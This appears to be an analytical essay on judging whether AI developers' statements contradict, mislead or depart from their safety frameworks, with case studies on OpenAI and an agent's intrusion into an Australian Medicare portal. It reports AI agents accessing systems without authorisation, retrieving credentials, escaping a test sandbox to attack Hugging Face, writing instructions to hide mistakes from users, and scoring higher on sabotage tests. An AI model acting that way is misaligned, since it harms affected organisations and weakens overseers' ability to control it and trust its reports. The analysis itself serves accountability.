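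Judgements need separate treatment because a sincere opinion can turn out wrong without being a false report, though it can still mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court considered a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had made some such inquiry, so its honest opinion could mislead them if it didn't disclose that it hadn't. By the same reasoning, anyone who reads "we judge the model to be below our threshold" will assume that the developer ran relevant tests.

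Pressure on developers is also a reason to ask for the evidence behind such judgements. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

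Policies differ from facts and judgements because a developer can state a policy sincerely and break it later. A developer that releases a model its policy forbids has broken that policy, even if it rewrites the policy the next day, but it has only changed its mind if it rewrites the policy before the release. California's SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework, but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

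Gallagher describes a departure by xAI from its own framework that needs little interpretation. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. The dispute is therefore about the scope of the rule, not the figures, and a reader can settle it by checking whether the framework contained an exception for coding models when xAI released this one.

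### A procedure in six questions

A reader can take any two claims through these questions in order. One pair may produce more than one finding.

1. **Do both claims report facts?** If one is a promise and the other describes what the developer did, check that the promise was in force on that date and covered that model. If it was and did, and the conduct doesn't fit, the developer departed from its policy. If both claims are conclusions from the same evidence, they are differing judgements. In either case, continue at question 4.
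2. **Do the model version, time, conditions and terms match?** If they don't, continue at question 4. If the accounts don't give them, ask the developer and mark the pair as unresolved.
3. **Could both claims be true?** If not, this is a direct contradiction.
4. **Has the developer learned that one of the claims was wrong, or is no longer right?** If it has, and it didn't tell the people who received that claim, the statement is outdated.
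5. **Does either account leave out a fact that would change what its recipient concludes or does?** If so, it is a misleading omission.
6. **If there is still no finding, do the rules allow the difference?** If they do, it is a permitted difference. If they don't, the developer has broken a reporting rule without misleading anyone, for example by failing to mark a harmless redaction.

None of the six findings establishes intent. A direct contradiction may come from a typing error, and a set of true statements may have been chosen to deceive. The letters of 4 and 16 March contradict each other, but if the developer sent the second to everyone who had received the first, it acted as an honest company should. If only one regulator got the second letter, the other recipients still have an outdated statement.

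The answer to the second question can decide whether two accounts contradict each other, as in a dispute between Google and The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher describes the dispute in her article for the group. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then added that Google had also run further safety evaluations.

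A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would make the spokesperson's first statement false. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a mode that reasons for longer can score higher without changing the underlying model. The two accounts stay unresolved at question 2 until Google states which checkpoint Deep Think used.

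### What the law treats as false or misleading

Four legal tests partly overlap with these six findings, though no statute uses the findings themselves. The tests differ in the state of mind they require and in how they treat silence.

| Legal test | What it covers | Fault required | Can silence alone break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, compliance with their framework | None stated, but an exception protects statements that were both in good faith and reasonable | No, though silence may break separate duties to publish and report |
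| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in answer to a formal request | Intention or negligence | Yes, if it leaves the answer incomplete |
| US consumer law, Section 5 of the FTC Act | Statements, omissions or practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | None | Usually not |
| US securities law, Rule 10b-5(b) | Untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | No |

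California's ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. An honest but careless statement therefore gets no protection, whereas a reasonable early report that later turns out wrong probably does. The exception applies only to statements. A large developer must also comply with its framework, and a sincere belief that it complied isn't by itself a defence against the charge that it didn't.

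The European wording is the broadest of the four, because an answer can be incomplete without being misleading. But it is written for cases where the European Commission has formally requested a document or information. The Commission would probably have to treat a misleading system card, or a defective report it had not formally requested, as a breach of some other duty in the Act.

Securities law has the most developed line between silence and half-truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company whose filings hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. The limit threatened demand for the heavy fuel oil that the company's subsidiary stored. The Supreme Court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even where another rule required disclosure, but that a half-truth can. It compared silence to a child not mentioning that he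 ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

Under this rule, a developer that sells shares doesn't commit fraud by telling investors nothing about its model's cyber skills. If it tells them that the model succeeds in 3% of simulated attacks but leaves out the 31% success rate without safeguards, the omission could make its statement misleading. The rule protects people who buy and sell securities, including shares in private companies, so a customer or a hacked organisation would need another basis for a claim.

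*SEC v. SolarWinds* shows how hard it is to see such a case through. Hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds' widely used network software, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of security. It alleged that a statement on the company's website described strong password and access controls while employees were discussing serious weaknesses internally. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about that web page proceed. SolarWinds had written the page for customers, but it was also part of the information available to investors.

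The judge also dismissed the claims about SolarWinds' first public filing on the attack, which the company made within days of learning of it, because those claims relied too much on hindsight. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case. No court decided whether the web page was fraudulent, so the 2024 decision shows only which claims can go forward, not which would win.

### Why materiality depends on the recipient

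A false or missing detail is material if it matters enough to affect a decision. In securities cases, American courts ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asks whether it would probably affect what a consumer buys or does. If a seller addresses a particular group, the Commission judges the claim from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. SB 53 uses "materially" without defining it, which leaves courts to decide whose decisions count. These could plausibly include the decisions of a state official, a member of the public or a business customer.

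The Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its size. The same approach shows why one omission can be harmless to one customer and serious for another. Suppose a model sends a user's files to an outside website about once in 100,000 tasks, and the developer tells nobody. A hobbyist who runs 50 tasks a year could expect one leak in 2,000 years. A bank that runs two million tasks a year could expect 20 leaks a year, each of which might include clients' account details, so it would want to know before signing the contract.

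Regulators may care about facts that would not affect any customer's purchase. For example, a model that searched unsuccessfully for its developer's passwords during training has harmed no customer, but a regulator responsible for loss of control would still want to know, because the attempt is evidence about what later models may do. Question 5 is therefore best judged by what the actual recipient had to decide. A useful register entry names that decision, such as "whether to connect the model to client records".

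### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place.

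The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had left out some of the required safeguards. The card describes measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking some users' identities. According to the Midas Project, a High cybersecurity rating also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. A misaligned model might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

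Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the claim. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

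Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed or updated its plan. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

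Three pairs of claims are involved here:

- **"Activating the associated safeguards" and the passage on page 29.** If "associated" means every safeguard that the framework attaches to a High rating, and the critics read the framework correctly, the introduction is false. If it means the cyber safeguards that the card goes on to describe, both passages are true. The pair stops at question 2, because the two sides give one term different meanings.
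- **No "long-range autonomy" and "improved long-horizon autonomy".** OpenAI used the second phrase in the card about the model's performance on simulated networks, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8. A model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, so the claims are compatible. The wording does weaken OpenAI's case, however. On the other side, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.
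- **The framework and the release.** This is the central pair, and the allegation is a departure from a stated policy. It depends on what the framework required on 5 February.

The card also includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reported Apollo's view that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's defence, that a model without autonomy doesn't need misalignment safeguards, is an argument of this kind. Apollo used short tests and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so the results provide little evidence about how long the model can work alone.

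Because OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework next to the rating, it can plausibly argue that it made its statement about compliance in good faith. That argument is weaker against the charge that it didn't follow the framework. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. Whether a court would treat a safety framework this way is an open question, but the reasoning fits, since OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

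The critics may or may not be right about the wording. Their argument about timing is stronger than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could easily have published a clearer rule before the release. When Nolan asked California's attorney general about the case, the office wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The issue came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models.

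### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a further allegation based on a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as explaining how its practices align with new legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU Code. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed in the framework to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is to receive a risk tier from one to three in every category, and the tier determines the precautions.

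OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentions a tier or has a section corresponding to any of the four categories. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken California's law at least three times this year. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

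OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explains how that approach fits particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed all three models under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

For cyber offence, the missing tier looks mostly like a labelling fault, since a reader who knows that Astra is Critical has learned at least as much as they would from a number from one to three. The omission is more serious for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment, so a regulator reading the Astra card would have good reason to want an assessment of that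 risk.

OpenAI may have assessed loss of control internally and assigned a tier without publishing it. In that case, it would not have departed from its framework on this point, but it would face another problem, because SB 53 probably required a summary of the assessment at release. If OpenAI made no assessment, it seems to have departed from the framework. Its best defense is to argue that its existing tests already amount to the promised assessment under another name. It could support that argument by publishing a table that matches each test to a category and a tier.

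Question 1 is harder to answer when a company has two frameworks, because the reader has to know which promises the law enforces. Gallagher describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. She considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. If she is right, Anthropic could break its voluntary policy without violating the framework it adopted to comply with the law. The register should therefore name the document and version that each compliance claim refers to.

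### OpenAI's process for disclosing misbehaviour

A system card can become outdated when a developer later sees a model do something that the card gave readers no reason to expect. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a process for reporting such behaviour and includes six cases. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI wrote that examples of misalignment may reveal weaknesses in safeguards or "challenge assumptions about model behaviour".

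Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. If the count starts when investigators choose the track, the target dates for a case assigned on Monday 7 December 2026 would be 15 December on the first track and 23 December on the second. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer, and OpenAI set no fixed timetable for them, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

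The most serious cases therefore have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, would have been one of them. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the final decision stays inside the company.

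The process followed criticism of OpenAI's earlier silence. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. On those facts, OpenAI was judging what deserved a report. Its silence would have been a misleading omission if it had given someone an apparently complete list of its agents' unauthorised activity that left out the wiki.

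OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* qualifies this claim by noting that the company has signed the EU Code. However, incident reports under the Code don't go to the public, and a model that invents some figures during training would hardly count as a serious incident. The Code therefore leaves a gap, which the new process partly fills.

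The deadlines are short compared with the company's previous practice. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to collect several cases or had added them to a new model's system card. According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered on 9 July that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models had written instructions to hide mistakes from users. The public report came ten weeks later. Anyone who relied on the GPT-5.6 system card in the meantime should check whether it disclosed this behaviour. If it didn't, and it gave a more reassuring picture of the model's honesty, the card was outdated or incomplete during those weeks.

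OpenAI's dates for the six cases differ from those in press coverage, but both can be true. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the behaviour "in the last six months", while Fried and Sabin place the earliest incident in October, eleven months before the post. In that incident, a model found the answer to a question about lakes and then uploaded its file to a public website so that it could cite it. Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the date of discovery, so the model acted in the autumn and OpenAI noticed in the spring. The Business Times wrote that OpenAI had released the reports over the past six months, but *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) and the other coverage show that it released all six together. The register should not attribute the newspaper's error to OpenAI.

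OpenAI warned readers not to take the six cases as evidence of how often its models misbehave. One case of a model hiding its mistakes would disprove a claim that the model never does so, but would be consistent with a measured rate of 1%. A new report also reaches only the people who read it. A customer who received an assurance by email in April, or a regulator with an earlier filing, still has the old account unless OpenAI corrects it with them directly.

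### Contradictions and changes of mind in ControlAI's list

Campaigners often use "inconsistent" more loosely than the procedure allows. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection that the campaign group ControlAI dates to January 2025, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. The entries on Anthropic and OpenAI give no dates or sources, so a reader has to find both before reaching a firm conclusion. Three of these entries lead to different answers.

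The first, and the strongest of the three, concerns Anthropic. ControlAI compares a statement that the company will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence". If Anthropic had made that promise publicly and it was still in force at the release in June 2024, the company departed from its policy. If Anthropic had dropped the promise before then, it changed its mind, and people who had relied on the promise could fairly ask when it told them. If the original statement was only a general intention, Anthropic broke no firm commitment. A reader can't tell which of these is true without the statement's original wording and date.

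The second concerns OpenAI's structure. ControlAI quotes the claim that OpenAI is a non-profit so that it can "stay accountable to humanity as a whole", then reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told shareholders that the company was considering becoming a for-profit corporation. The two statements don't contradict each other, because an organisation can be a non-profit while it considers changing. Together they suggest a change of mind about something that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard. Someone who had donated money or taken a job because of that safeguard would have wanted to hear about the plan early, so it is more useful to ask when OpenAI disclosed the plan than whether the statements conflict.

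In the third, ControlAI quotes Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us", and sets it beside his later prediction that artificial general intelligence will "change the world much less than we think". The first remark describes what could happen if things go badly, and the second describes what he expects to happen. A person can believe both, so they don't contradict each other. The shift in emphasis may be convenient for a company seeking investment, but it could also reflect an honest revision of the odds.

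A change of policy can still matter more than a contradiction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified dangers. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". If a company announces such a change openly, its old and new policies each accurately describe its position at the time, so they do not count as a contradiction under the procedure. But a government that had relied on the old commitment would have lost a protection, and it would need to know when the policy changed and which models the company released before and after.

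## Comparing the accounts of one incident, the Medicare portal intrusion

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training got into non-public parts of an Australian government website without permission. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes spending totals for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, handles individual patients' claims on separate systems. OpenAI later described the intrusion to the agency, the public and a parliamentary committee, so readers can apply the test for contradictions to real accounts.

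According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model struggled to get the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It was an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of the public products.

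### The timeline

On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, formally presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, which supplies most of the dates up to 15 September. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, Guardian Australia reported the meeting of 1 September. The dates after 15 September come from press coverage.

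| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
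| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
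| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology and a fuller account | 102 |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testifies in Sydney | 109 |
| 23 November | The minister tables the papers | 157 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it. The email then went unread for about 35 hours because of the inbox it was sent to, and the news took roughly another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

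OpenAI found the incident only after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face prompted it to search "billions" of older training runs, so the first 54 days are not evidence of concealment. The 29 days are harder to excuse because the security team had a written record by then.

The papers are good evidence of what officials did with the email, since officials wrote many of the messages. The date of 12 August is less well supported because it concerns OpenAI's internal records, and so presumably relies on the company's own account.

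### Four accounts side by side

The table compares OpenAI's email to the agency with Kwon's testimony, the tabled papers and later public statements, including some by Australian ministers. A dash means the press coverage reports no claim on that point.

| Point | Email, 10 September | Public statements, 24–29 September | Kwon, 6 October | Tabled papers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the intrusion | – | "June" (OpenAI); 18 June (Albanese) | – | 19 June | Permitted difference |
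| Date of discovery | – | Mid-August | – | By 12 August | Permitted difference |
| Name for the event | A "security vulnerability" | Access that was not authorised | Access that the models were "not directed to" make | – | Arguably a misleading omission in the email |
| Credentials | "No evidence" of access | Retrieved | – | – | Outdated statement or direct contradiction, depending on when OpenAI knew |
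| Files written | One small test file | "Files" | – | – | Probably a permitted difference |
| Reason for the delay | – | – | OpenAI wanted more facts first | Record made at least 29 days before the email | Late, but no contradiction |
| Use of AI to write the email | – | – | "I don't think so", with an offer to check | – | Unresolved |

The two dates for the intrusion differ because of time zones. When it was between 4am and 5am on 19 June in Canberra, it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Albanese probably repeated a date that OpenAI had given in its own time. The apology is likewise dated 28 September on OpenAI's website, although Australians read it on the 29th. A register therefore needs to record the time zone as well as the date.

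KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives a third date for the intrusion, 18 July. This looks like a reporting error, because the other coverage of Albanese's announcement gives June.

The accounts also differ slightly on the date of discovery. HotNews.ro puts it almost a month before the meeting of 1 September, which would mean early August. That is consistent with the papers, which show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it would make the delay about a week longer.

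### Whether the agent took credentials

The most serious difference concerns credentials, the passwords and keys used to log in. In the email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials. Nineteen days later, OpenAI published a statement listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as IT-Online and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) report.

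The two claims could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other directly. The email described what OpenAI's review had found by 10 September. If reviewers found the credentials later, the email was accurate when OpenAI sent it but became outdated. If the review notes already listed the credentials by that date, the email was false.

OpenAI may also have used "credentials" in two senses. The email listed credentials next to "personal information", which could suggest people's login details, while in the later statement the word could include keys that one program uses to connect to another. The email did disclose that the model had read internal settings, where programmers often store such keys. On this reading the email would not be false, but an agency's security staff could hardly have been expected to guess that meaning.

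The difference matters because an agency that has been told an intruder doesn't have its credentials may not replace them at once. OpenAI may have corrected the claim at the briefing on 22 September, in which case Services Australia relied on it for 12 days at most. If not, the agency may have learned of the error from a public apology. The practical damage was probably limited, because staff were strengthening the system by 14 September and the government later closed the portal.

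OpenAI gave a third account between these two. On 24 September a spokesperson said that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The statement was true because "included" doesn't imply a complete list, but few readers would guess that it left out source code and credentials. If OpenAI knew about them by then, the omission was misleading, though less harmful than the one in the email, since the public had no passwords to change.

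OpenAI's email, its spokesperson's comment and its apology agree on one point, that the company had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records. The Australian government also said that nobody's personal information had been accessed, but it had OpenAI's briefing as well as its own investigation to draw on, so the two statements are not fully independent.

Australian ministers also made claims that went out of date. On 24 September, Marles said the agents' dealings with three other agencies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. Unless OpenAI had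 told Marles that nothing unusual happened, the register should attribute the error to him.

### An intrusion reported as a vulnerability

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* quotes the opening of OpenAI's email, which notified the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". It also quotes OpenAI's advice that the responsible team investigate the weakness and its offer of a briefing. The email resembles the routine reports people send when they find flaws in other organisations' software, although OpenAI's own model had exploited this flaw.

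The label was accurate, because the vulnerability existed and the agency confirmed it. Further down in the email, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had read internal files and created a file on the server. The minister later described the notice as advice that an agent "had accessed infrastructure behind the public-facing" portal. A careful reader of the whole email would have understood that OpenAI's model had gained access to internal systems.

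The label still seems to have influenced how people handled the email. Agency staff treated it as a tip-off and spent the first days checking whether the flaw was real. According to KBIA, the government wasn't confident until the briefing on 22 September that it knew what the agent had been doing. Even on 24 September, Albanese said he assumed the agent's research had commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI explained in its apology that the research was a training task.

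"Misleading omission" is a fair but uncertain finding for the email. The papers do not show that an official ranked the email as low priority because of its first line, and slow procedures at the agency could account for much of the delay.

In its apology, OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed websites in ways they were not "authorised" to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Kwon told the committee they had done so in ways they were "not directed to". A person can have permission to do something without being directed to do it, so Kwon conceded less than OpenAI had. This could matter legally, because liability under computer-crime laws usually depends on whether access was authorised, and an Australian taskforce was examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. But the two phrases are compatible, and OpenAI had already published anything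 that Kwon's left out.

### Kwon's answer about the email

At the hearing, Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked Kwon whether OpenAI's staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon answered "I don't think so" and offered to check. Guardian Australia then reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to generate parts of it, including its wording and formatting. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* adds that a person familiar with the incident told the newspaper that people had reviewed and sent the final text.

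Kwon's answer and the newspaper's report don't directly contradict each other. He stated a belief and made clear that he hadn't confirmed it, so he could have been sincere but mistaken. The question was also vague. An executive who takes "writing an email with AI" to mean having AI write the whole email might answer no, even if he knows that colleagues use AI to polish their sentences. The report also relies on unnamed sources, so it isn't conclusive.

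OpenAI still had to follow up on the offer to check. Qubit's *Napi abszurd* (2026), published on 8 October, says that OpenAI had not responded to Guardian Australia and was expected to give more details after its internal investigation. Kwon had also told the committee that detailed answers to technical questions would follow. The next step is therefore to look for a written answer in the committee's records. If OpenAI confirmed the report internally and never told the committee, Kwon's testimony would be out of date.

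Using AI to draft the email matters little by itself, since an email drafted by a model can be accurate. It would matter if the model introduced a mistake that the human reviewers missed. The sentence about credentials is the first one to check, and successive drafts of the email would show who or what wrote it.

### What Altman knew on 1 September

Altman met Marles at least 20 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident and nine days before the company reported it. He didn't mention the incident. Critics saw this as a missed chance to tell the government directly, and it was one regardless of what Altman knew.

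The security team's record shows that someone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, but it doesn't establish that Altman did, so he may not have been hiding anything. If nobody had told him, that was a remarkable failure of internal communication, because the company let him meet a government's second most senior minister without telling him that its model had broken into that government's website. If he did know, his silence looks much worse. It would amount to a misleading omission if he also gave Marles assurances about the safety of OpenAI's agents or its record with other people's systems.

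The published facts don't show which of these possibilities is correct, but it could be clear from the briefing notes and any message that told Altman about the incident before the meeting.

In early September, after the German wiki incident became public, OpenAI acknowledged that its practices for disclosing misalignment needed to expand. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it added that it was "working with dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide on these issues". An Australian official could have taken this to mean that OpenAI would already have told their government about anything important. OpenAI's silence didn't contradict the statement, which made no such promise, but it offered reassurance while Services Australia was still waiting to hear about the intrusion.

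### Late, and sent to the wrong place

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's was none of these, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Only completeness bears on whether the accounts agree, because an email that arrives a month late in an obscure inbox can still be true in every detail.

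OpenAI has admitted the other two faults. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and should use "all the right channels". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This is a common reason for delay and may well be true, but the result doesn't support it much. After at least 29 days of fact-finding, OpenAI sent five paragraphs that left officials unsure what the agent had done and included a claim about credentials that no longer held up by the end of the month.

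At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He was describing a hypothetical case to a committee that was criticising Anthropic's competitor, so Anthropic can be held to his promise, but it isn't evidence of how the company behaves.

The blame for the delay in telling the public is more divided. OpenAI had told the government by 10 September, and Albanese announced the incident two weeks later. The tabled messages show staff worrying that the company would announce the incident before the government was ready. Telling an affected organisation before everyone else is a permitted difference in timing, especially while attackers can still exploit a weakness. The early notice also gave ministers time to prepare their own announcement.

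### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical changes apply to the environments where it trains and tests models. It blocked live internet access there, so agents read stored copies of web pages, and it expanded its monitoring. It also paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. These measures may prevent a repeat. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff to review it urgently.

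*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports Kwon's promise that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and then send regular updates. The article also describes a review of agents' activity going back to November 2025. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company also said it would support mandatory reporting, which Australia was considering.

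There is some early evidence of faster notification. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* says that in the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. This may be the case involving the state's national parks service that OpenAI later added to its public apology. If so, the company told the affected government quickly and corrected its list of known incidents, which it had not done in August.

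Faster reports will also contain more errors, so the promise of regular updates is as important as the promise of speed. If the September email had gone out on 13 August with the same sentence about credentials, Services Australia would have known about the intrusion four weeks earlier, but it would still have needed an update from OpenAI when that sentence stopped being true.

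## How a regulator gets the records behind an account, California and OpenAI

In the Medicare case, Australian officials had their own copy of OpenAI's email and could inspect their own portal, but a regulator often has only the developer's version of an incident. The alerts, the logs of what the agents did and the messages between staff are on the developer's computers, so the regulator has to make the developer hand them over or find copies elsewhere.

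California has faced this problem since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. The agents had escaped a test environment and reached the internet while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks.

### Five accounts in four months

Hugging Face published the first account of the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to autonomous agents running on a model the company could not identify. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and had more than 17,000 recorded events from it, so a second set of records existed outside OpenAI from the start.

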